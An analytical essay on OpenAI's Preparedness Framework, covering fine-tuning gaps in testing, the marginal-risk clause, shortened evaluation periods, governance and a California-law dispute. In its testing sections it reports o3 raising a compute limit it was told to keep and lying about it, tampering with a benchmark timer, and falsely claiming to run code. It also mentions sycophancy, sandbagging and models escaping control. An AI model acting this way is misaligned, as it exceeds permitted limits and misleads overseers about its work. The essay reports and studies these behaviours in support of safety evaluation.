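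The reasoning is that tests should match what an attacker could do. Someone typing into ChatGPT can't retrain the model, so a score from a retrained copy would exaggerate what that person could do. Mowshowitz liked fitting the tests to expected conditions, but he noted that a rating then holds only for those conditions. He wanted OpenAI to state them in the rating, for example by saying that a model is Medium if nobody can fine-tune it.

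The gap is dangerous because removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything. A version that never refuses will answer a question about a failed laboratory procedure as well as it can, but a copy trained on thousands of solved examples might answer considerably better. Targeted training made a large difference in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, though the gain in biology might be larger or smaller.

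Theft is the clearest way for testing without fine-tuning to cause harm. Suppose a model scores just below the High threshold without fine-tuning but would cross it with fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't have to give it the security controls for High, so it is easier to steal, and a thief with the weights could fine-tune it to reach the High capability that OpenAI's test missed.

An underestimate of one model's capability can also carry over to models fine-tuned from it. In a footnote, OpenAI says that if it has already found a model to be below High, models it fine-tunes from that one will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe their capability has grown significantly.

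OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Stein-Perlman replied that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound. He suggested adding a safety buffer to account for capabilities that better methods would have revealed. If fine-tuning typically added ten points to a test score, OpenAI could treat a model as High once it came within ten points of the threshold. This would address much of Adler's concern and cost less than fine-tuning a copy for every misuse, but the framework contains no buffer.

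### The halt at Critical

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three Tracked Categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none in April 2025, and the examples in the framework's appendix are for High. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop work on any model that reached Critical that month.

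The halt is stricter in one respect than the 2023 rule it replaced. It omits the earlier exemption for work that makes a model safer, so, read literally, it would stop safety training too.

The 2025 framework is weaker about when to stop training. In a scenario from the 2023 version, OpenAI discovers a better way of prompting its models and forecasts that one still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. It stops training until it has mitigations that would keep the score at High. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to add safeguards when it forecasts Critical, but lists the halt as a response to a model reaching that threshold.

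The condition for ending the halt also looks easy to meet, because OpenAI only has to specify a standard. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying a standard without implementing it wouldn't be enough. But OpenAI writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical capabilities, and he asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He also argued that a pause has to begin before a model reaches Critical, since a company that waits may already have the dangerous system on its computers. OpenAI could answer that detailed safeguards for a model nobody had yet built would have been guesswork, and that the halt protected the public in the meantime. But OpenAI would then be writing the standard when it had a valuable model in hand and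 the most to lose from delay. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it paused internal work on the model only where that work didn't yet meet its new security controls.

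## The clause on rivals' releases

The duties described so far depend on what OpenAI's own models can do. Section 4.3 of the 2025 version, "Marginal risk", also lets OpenAI change those duties because of what another developer has done. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to some baseline, which here is a world that already contains a rival's poorly protected model. OpenAI called the clause a clarification in its list of changes, but it was new. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the London non-profit GovAI, found no comparison with competitors' models in the 2023 version.

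### When OpenAI may use it

The clause applies when another frontier developer has a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category and hasn't given it safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
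- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

A rival's weak protections in biology therefore give OpenAI no grounds for relaxing its own in cybersecurity. But OpenAI doesn't say how it would confirm what a competitor has done, or whether anyone outside the company would check. It also doesn't promise to name the competitor, to say how far it is lowering its safeguards, or to publish the validating information rather than share it privately.

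The framework and the accompanying announcement also differ on what triggers the clause. Under the framework, a rival need only "develop or release" a dangerous system. In the announcement, OpenAI mentions only a release and promises to confirm first that "the risk landscape has actually changed". The announcement's version makes more sense, because an unreleased model doesn't help an outside attacker unless somebody steals it, and so gives OpenAI little reason to loosen its own safeguards.

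### The quieter route

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the SAG decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it weighs the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models, using public evidence of those models' safeguards. This step doesn't require rigorous confirmation, an announcement or safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause changes the level of protection that OpenAI requires, while the SAG's comparison helps it decide whether a particular release is safe enough. But the two routes could easily have the same result. Suppose OpenAI normally requires a model to withstand expert testers for 100 hours, and a new model withstands them for only 40. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 40 hours under the clause and announce the change. Or the SAG could note that testers can get the same help from a rival's model within five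 hours, conclude that OpenAI's release would add little danger, and recommend it. The framework doesn't specify when that kind of reasoning counts as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

OpenAI partly closes this gap elsewhere in the framework by promising to publish, for major releases, its reasoning and any other context that was decisive. If a competitor's model was decisive, the system card should therefore mention it, unless OpenAI redacts that information. The SAG's comparison is narrower than the clause in that it covers only models a competitor has deployed.

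### The argument for matching the world as it is

OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a careless release elsewhere would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If another company's model will help anyone make a pathogen, a person whom ChatGPT refuses can use that model instead. OpenAI's refusal then delays the attacker by a few minutes, while the same safeguard may still turn away students and researchers with legitimate questions.

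Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. They also suggest a motive that no company states in its framework: safeguards take time and money, and a developer that is alone in keeping them may lose ground to competitors.

Mowshowitz, who disliked most of the revision, had some sympathy for this part. He thought the clause would create good incentives if developers could agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. A company that skipped safeguards to get ahead would gain less if its rivals could follow. He particularly liked the public acknowledgement because OpenAI would draw attention to another lab's irresponsibility, and he wanted OpenAI to also name the lab and explain what it had done.

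Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when it didn't apply, especially against a competitor whose models were well behind. The wording allows this because it compares the two companies' safeguards but not how far their models have gone past a threshold. A rival's model might have barely reached High in biology while OpenAI's was close to Critical, and slightly better safeguards on the much stronger model could still leave the public in more danger. Only the first condition, on overall risk, would count against such a release. Mowshowitz proposed that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and should have all of the rival's protections and more, with a trusted third party judging both.

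### The argument that the least careful developer sets the standard

The first press coverage made the clause sound looser than it is. In Fortune, Goldman and Kahn quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" but left out the conditions in the next sentence. The Decoder did report that overall risk must not increase. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune he took the line to mean that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

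Neither of them discussed the conditions, and OpenAI wrote the third one specifically to avoid such a race. That condition would probably prevent the simplest kind of race. Suppose two developers both follow OpenAI's clause, and one lowers its safeguards to just above the other's. The second can't respond by lowering its own, because it would then be less protective than the rival it was citing. But this works only if both agree on whose safeguards are weaker. Mowshowitz wanted an outside judge partly because two labs might each claim that the other was the reckless one.

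The clause also can't restrain a developer that has no such rule. If that developer releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, that low level becomes the new minimum for every developer that cites the release. Williams and colleagues develop this more serious form of the critics' argument in detail, breaking the decision to lower safeguards into three judgements, each easy for a company to get wrong.

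OpenAI must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. An outsider has less evidence and may have to rely on published results that exaggerate what a model can do.

The developer must next show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret, and an outsider can't find them all by prompting the model. A developer could therefore mistake a well-protected model for a careless release and lower its own safeguards in response.

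The hardest judgement is whether overall risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that, for deliberate misuse, it would do so only if attackers knew that the rival's model could help them, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using two weakly protected models together. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, since different models have different strengths. An attacker might also use the best-known product, which in many cases would be ChatGPT.

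OpenAI's argument is weaker still when the danger comes from the model itself. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. The second model adds nearly as much risk as the first, so the SAG would have little reason to relax protections against misalignment just because a competitor had none.

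Williams and colleagues also note that such a comparison is unusual in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation instead ties newcomers to good practice, through the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

### Two examples with invented numbers

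In the first example, a careless developer releases a dangerous model, which puts the risk to the world at 100. Six other developers, each with a clause like OpenAI's, then lower their safeguards one after another while staying slightly more protective than the careless one. Each adds 10% to the risk at the time and decides that the increase is too small to be meaningful. The risk rises to 110, 121, 133, 146, 161 and finally 177, so together the six have added 77%.

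In the second example, a rival's safeguards let through 200 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, while OpenAI's let through 2. OpenAI lowers its safeguards until they let through 180. It now gives dangerous help 90 times as often, but it is still more protective than the rival.

The effect of the second change depends on what attackers do. If they send 1,000 requests to each company and never switch, the number that succeed rises 88%, from 202 to 380. If they all already use the weaker model, OpenAI's change makes no difference.

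| Requirement | Six small steps | One large drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigorous confirmation | No obstacle, since the careless release is real | No obstacle, since the rival's safeguards are much weaker |
| No meaningful increase in overall risk | Blocks the later steps if companies measure from the original 100; may block none if they measure from the latest level | Blocks the change if many attackers would stay with OpenAI's model; permits it if they would all use the rival's |
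| Public acknowledgement | Blocks nothing, but lets outsiders count the steps | Blocks nothing, and OpenAI needn't reveal the size of the drop |
| Safeguards more protective than the rival's | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing |

The first condition is therefore nearly the only constraint in both cases, and it depends the most on OpenAI's own judgement. A fixed baseline would help with the small steps. OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for its High biological threshold but gives no date for the one in this clause. A limit on how far safeguards could fall from their original level would help with the large drop. Mowshowitz's stricter version of the third condition would not, because OpenAI could keep every protection the rival has, add one more and still discard most of its own.

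*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about the whole industry, warning that companies that measure risk against their competitors could collectively weaken standards. Williams and colleagues call gradual weakening a "boiling frog" effect, because each decision looks justified on its own.

### Similar provisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI was not the first to adopt such a provision, and its conditions are stricter in some ways than its main rivals'. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that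 posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation, which OpenAI doesn't promise, but it didn't promise to stay more protective than the other developer. It kept this provision in version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025, which it replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but could still adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

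### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

There is no confirmed case of OpenAI using the clause, though the evidence doesn't rule one out. Williams and colleagues, writing six months after the clause appeared, give no example. None of the nine items that OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists between 7 October and 9 November 2026 announces an adjustment in its title. But OpenAI could acknowledge an adjustment in a system card without mentioning it in a headline. The SAG could also have given weight to rivals' models in any of its reviews without using the clause.

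The changes OpenAI described in August 2026, while it was rewriting the framework, were toward stricter precautions, as were its pauses that summer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* (2026) lists stronger monitoring, earlier work on safeguards during development, and tougher protections when OpenAI scales up the later stages of training. This is only modest evidence of restraint under competition, because a developer that reaches a threshold first can't yet cite a careless rival to justify loosening its safeguards. The clause becomes useful once others catch up, and OpenAI's chief scientist said in August that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

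## Reports of shortened testing before release

Competition can weaken safety work without any change to the rules if a company gives its testers less time. On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the 2025 version, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had up to six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers now had less than a week.

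The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). That is a lot of sources for such a story, but the public doesn't know who they are or which tests each of them saw. One person familiar with the testing of o3, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, called the haste "a recipe for disaster". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke on the record, but about incentives rather than how long testers had. Later coverage, such as Chivers's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), relayed the same story and doesn't independently confirm it.

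Six months may also be an unusually long baseline. Windows Central cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests. If that is right, the rush began about a year before the 2025 revision, so the revision didn't cause it. Short testing didn't violate the framework either, because neither version set a minimum testing period.

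### What a hurried test can miss

The Financial Times's sources complained of too little time for testing, tests on versions other than the one OpenAI released, and too little fine-tuning. Any of these problems could lead OpenAI to rate a dangerous model as safe.

Time matters because testers rarely know at the start how to bring out a model's full capabilities. They try a prompt or a tool, look at where the model failed, change the set-up and try again. A person who spoke to the Financial Times said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If testers had a 5% chance each working day of finding the method that reveals a dangerous skill, they would have a 23% chance of finding it within five days and a 99.8% chance within 120 working days, or about six months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, warned that short tests could lead people to systematically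 overestimate how safe models are.

Another complaint was that testers received checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Testing a checkpoint can't show what any later training adds. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called testing checkpoints instead of final models bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final ones.

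OpenAI had already disclosed a case of this. In the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card, it explained that it had improved o1 after a near-final checkpoint, mainly in following formats and instructions, and had decided that its earlier frontier tests still applied. Those changes may have been harmless. However, when o3 and the smaller o4-mini did better than older models in a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI attributed this partly to better tool use and instruction following. The new models kept to the objective and ran complex commands correctly. Training unrelated to hacking can therefore make a model better at it, and the only way to be sure that an old result still holds is to repeat the test.

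Some coverage exaggerated the complaint about fine-tuning. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests, with custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts, only on older and weaker models. In the o3-mini card, for example, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve one biological task but gave no such result for any newer model. City AM made a broader claim, writing that, according to some researchers, OpenAI was no longer rigorously testing for risks such as biological weapons, but OpenAI had run four sets of biology tests on o3.

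OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. This answer is weak because OpenAI had itself promised such tests in 2023. Its o3 results also show that scores depend heavily on which version is tested. In one biology test, models had to find the error in a laboratory protocol, and the median expert scored 42%. Of the o3 and o4-mini versions tested, only an o3 with web access and extra training to stop it refusing scored at least as high. OpenAI warned that online discussion of the questions might have inflated scores on this test. Even so, anyone who saw only the other versions' results would have concluded that the models were worse than a typical expert.

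### What the outside testers of o3 reported

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, five days after the story appeared. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days. METR said it had relatively little time, according to a post by the journalist Kyle Wiggers quoted in Mowshowitz's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*.

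This is the best confirmation of the Financial Times story, because the number comes from OpenAI and the complaint from a named organisation. It supports two of the reported complaints, since METR had about two weeks to test and its results were for earlier versions. The claim that some testers had less than a week still depends on unnamed sources.

METR found that o3 succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a person about 90 minutes. This exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends, which weakens OpenAI's argument that more frequent upgrades call for quicker tests. An upgrade can be large even without a major new training run, and a model that exceeds forecasts deserves longer testing.

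METR didn't think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it cautioned that testing a fully trained model gives outsiders only limited assurance. It suggested testing during development and allowing for abilities that testers fail to draw out. More testing time alone wouldn't have solved this problem. METR had written that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview, an earlier model.

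The evidence from other testers says less about time:

- **Apollo Research**, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes lied about its work. In one test o3 had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such scheming unlikely. OpenAI didn't say how long Apollo had.
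- **Pattern Labs**, a security company, reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.
- **The American and British government AI institutes** also had early access, but OpenAI's account of the outside assessments includes no findings from them. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had published a joint technical report on their tests before release.

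Mowshowitz judged the testing time "clearly inadequate" and thought OpenAI had done too little to equip the model with good scaffolding for the tests. He still considered OpenAI's efforts much better than those of many other developers, and gave the company credit for publishing the card on time when Google had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When automated tests can replace time

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the shorter schedule by saying that automation had allowed "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The 2025 version turned this into policy by combining what Stein-Perlman described as cheap scalable evaluations with rigorous but less frequent deep dives.

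Heidecke has a point, because much of the slow work in a good test comes before anyone runs it. For its long-form biology questions, OpenAI worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific on the questions and a detailed marking scheme. It then used an AI model as the marker and checked the marks against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI can now reuse the questions on each new model and run them repeatedly. It ran its automated tests on o3 throughout training and again on the versions it was about to release, which partly answers the complaint about checkpoints.

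However, tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI noted that its long-form biology test was "reaching saturation", meaning that models were becoming too good for the test to distinguish between them. Replacing it will take months of the kind of expert work that automation was supposed to save.

An automatic score can also be wrong in ways that only a person reading the transcripts would notice. METR asked o3 to make a program for a graphics chip run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring instead. In some cases it altered the timer so that the program appeared to finish almost instantly. METR scored these attempts as zero, but without human review they would have received high scores. A model that hid its abilities would score too low, which is a more dangerous error, and METR acknowledged that it might not have been able to detect this in o3.

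A fixed set of tests also can't catch a problem that nobody thought to test for. In spring 2025, ChatGPT began flattering its users and encouraging delusions. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". More time to run the same tests wouldn't have helped, but a cheap automated test for flattery might have.

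Automation can also help find unexpected problems. The research group Transluce had human testers and AI agents hold more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3, then used software to search the transcripts for odd behaviour. In 71 of them, o3's replies included claims that it had run code on its own laptop, which doesn't exist. This kind of automation makes up for lost testing time better than a fixed list of questions does, because it raises the chance of finding something new each day.

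Some tests take a long time to run. Astra spent 29 hours on its attack on a browser. OpenAI could run a hundred such attempts in parallel, but testers who then wanted to change the set-up and try again would have to wait another day or more. The minimum time for a serious test is therefore likely to grow as models take on longer tasks.

Shortened testing matters more when a model is close to a threshold. If a model is far below High, a quick test that underestimates it somewhat will still give the right rating. There was little room for error with o3, since OpenAI repeated its February warning about biology in the system card. All four biology tests it listed for o3 were sets of questions. A trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with the model's help would have tested the High threshold more directly. The model was a good candidate for a deep dive, but under the framework, OpenAI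 could choose whether to do one.

### Missing and late system cards

Outsiders can judge OpenAI's testing only if the company publishes information about it. On 14 April 2025, after the Financial Times story and before the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model.

OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not frontier. For catastrophic risks this explanation is reasonable, because OpenAI already offered stronger reasoning models. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and it had published a system card for GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI claimed substantial gains over GPT-4o in some kinds of coding, and reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

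The security company SplxAI soon tested the new model, GPT-4.1, in more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its test concerned everyday misuse, not severe harm. If OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.1, readers could have compared SplxAI's results with OpenAI's own. In May OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with selected safety results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models covered.

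Other cards were late or missing. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 but didn't publish its card until 25 February, so the first subscribers used it for three weeks before they could read that it was close to the High threshold in biology. In April, Mowshowitz had asked for separate tests and a separate card for o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation on each answer. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June, it referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. That doesn't fully address his concern, since extra computation can improve a model's answers and o3 was already near a threshold. Without a separate card, outsiders have only the company's word that it ran the tests, though a missing card doesn't prove that it skipped any.

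### Testing from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In November 2025, OpenAI published its fullest account of outside testing, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. It reported that independent groups had assessed GPT-5 for long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The groups tested early checkpoints, and those testing biology and cybersecurity also had versions with fewer safeguards. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, which may make deliberate underperformance easier to spot. This is good access, but OpenAI didn't say how much time the groups had for testing.

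OpenAI did do demanding fine-tuning for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released to the public. It trained them to be as dangerous as it could and asked outside experts to review the method. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the training. It was probably a sensible use of the experts' time, since few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. But nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, and the 2025 version of the framework didn't require it.

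The account also includes extracts from the testers' contracts, which help explain why so few testers have complained in public. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for accuracy and confidentiality. Under one extract, anything a tester learns from an unreleased model is confidential, and "unreleased" covers individual snapshots. A group that tested only an early checkpoint could therefore need permission to publish its results even after the final model was released. OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, and says it never makes payment depend on the findings. Still, a tester that thinks it had too little time may need OpenAI's approval to say so in its report.

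By 2026 OpenAI was releasing some models in stages. In June Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, according to two people who spoke to The Information. A limited release gives a company more time to find problems before the public gets the model, although the partners are already using it for real work.

For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model, repairs to the weaknesses they found, and automated attacks to check the repairs. OpenAI had also begun to require an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, which moves some of the testing to well before release. The overview doesn't give the length of any testing period. OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and released it on 3 September, so the company had at least 27 days to act on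 what it knew, though outside testers may not have had the model for all of that time.

| Release | Known testing time | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Up to six months | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Little time for the safety team | Unnamed people, through press reports |
| o3 (April 2025) | 15 days for METR | OpenAI |
| o3 (April 2025) | Less than a week for some testers | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
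| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Several weeks to review the fine-tuning | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No figure in OpenAI's account of outside testing | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | At least 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the release | The dates of OpenAI's announcements |

The Financial Times was therefore right about the main point for o3, at least in METR's case. It is much harder to tell whether testers of later models had more time, because OpenAI's general accounts describe the kind of access they had but omit the dates. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of days and the model version for every outside group, as it did for METR in April 2025.

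## Who can hold OpenAI to the framework

Outside testers usually need OpenAI's approval to publish, so the people in the best position to notice if OpenAI breaks a commitment mostly work for the company. Under the 2025 version, as before, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review decisions and require reports.

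Altman or his delegate also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who wants another year therefore needs the approval of the person whose plans the group may have to oppose. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group can catch mistakes that leadership would want to fix, but it offers little protection if leadership understands the risk and wants to launch anyway.

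Altman sat on the board's safety committee when it was formed in May 2024 but had left by that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. That made the committee more independent. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI's leaders to wait for the committee before a launch, or to tell the public when they reject the SAG's advice.

OpenAI changed who ran this process in early 2025 without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of the Preparedness team since July 2024, left that post to become an intern on a healthcare team. He disclosed the move on LinkedIn on 14 April, the day before the new framework came out. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had divided the Preparedness team's work among several teams and brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months.

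The spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version and that rotating the SAG's leadership was deliberate, so the change is weak evidence that OpenAI was sidelining safety. But Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also left the role without a public announcement, and the framework names none of the SAG's members, so outsiders can't judge the panel's expertise or independence.

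### Audits, drills and reports from staff

OpenAI promised independent audits in 2023. It now offers outside testing of a model's capabilities instead, but only if it thinks a release warrants it and only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside tests of safeguards.

Testing a model also differs from auditing a company's evaluations, which means checking whether the company's own tests were sound and support its rating. METR could measure how well o3 did on long tasks without learning whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures. The 2025 version does call for regular third-party audits of the security controls on models rated High, but those audits cover protection against theft and intrusion, not risk ratings.

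OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority because it preferred to attack and assess its safeguards continuously. Continuous testing will probably reveal more technical flaws than one exercise a year. But unlike attacks on a filter, a drill also tests whether the right staff hear about a problem in time and whether managers let them shut a model down when a launch is due.

The 2025 version gives employees more of a role. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. The summaries could be valuable, since one former employee complained of never being able to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. But OpenAI investigates suspected violations itself and doesn't promise to publish its findings.

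### What the text strictly demands

In their academic critique, Coggins and colleagues tested whether any of these provisions would bind a leader who wanted to ignore them. They used affordance theory, a psychological theory of what objects let people do. A locked door prevents entry, while a "staff only" sign discourages it. The researchers applied the theory to passages that give a role to OpenAI's leadership, the SAG or the board committee.

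The researchers found no demands in the framework and graded only one provision as a refusal, the strongest grade for blocking an action. That provision protects leadership, because it stops the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) from holding up a decision by withholding its participation. The researchers also concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities.

Some of the paper's argument is unconvincing. It bases its claim of encouragement on OpenAI's removal of the Medium label, but the 2023 version had expressly allowed the release of Medium models. It also states that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the announcement of its formation, though he had left the committee a year before the paper appeared. Its tables of graded passages omit one of the framework's firmest rules, that High models "must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the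 risk before deployment.

The researchers found no demands in the framework, mainly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no contract or statute could demand anything either, since these also depend on institutions to enforce them. The second half of the researchers' model covers conditions such as enforcement, but they graded only the framework's wording, and they list the regulatory environment among the things they did not study systematically.

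A strict reading of the framework is a fair way to find out what OpenAI could do without breaking its word, though it predicts OpenAI's behavior poorly because companies often keep promises that nobody can enforce. Strict reading became more important in January 2026, when a California law gave the wording of such documents legal force.

### California's law and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The act also bans misleading statements about compliance. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar document.

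The California law largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said developers basically have to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. They may also change their plans. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, or about 0.0001% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

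### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, and had therefore violated California's law.

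OpenAI's system card supports part of the allegation. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not protect against harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. It argued that the framework did not require such safeguards for this model.

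In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the 2025 version, but not next to the requirement.

| Column in the framework's table | What it says about High cybersecurity |
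| --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. There is no mention of long-range autonomy. |
| Associated risk | Attacks could grow in number. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could also stop the company from tracking all other risks. |
| Safeguards | OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. There is no mention of long-range autonomy. |

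OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so a reader could take each safeguard to apply only where the matching risk exists. Even Stein-Perlman, in his AI Lab Watch post, had been unsure how long-range autonomy fitted in.

The rest of the framework favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI can cite a model's lack of autonomous ability as one of the claims showing that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and the framework suggests a test of long-range autonomy as evidence. There would be little reason to list that claim there if a lack of autonomy removed the need for the safeguards. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to make a case for safe internal use, and could have argued in it that the model lacked autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous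 to him. Gallagher reports, in the Midas Project's own account, that Mowshowitz and Adler agreed.

OpenAI would also have had trouble proving its claim about autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes, along with the judgement of experts including the SAG. The results were mixed:

- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
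- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations.
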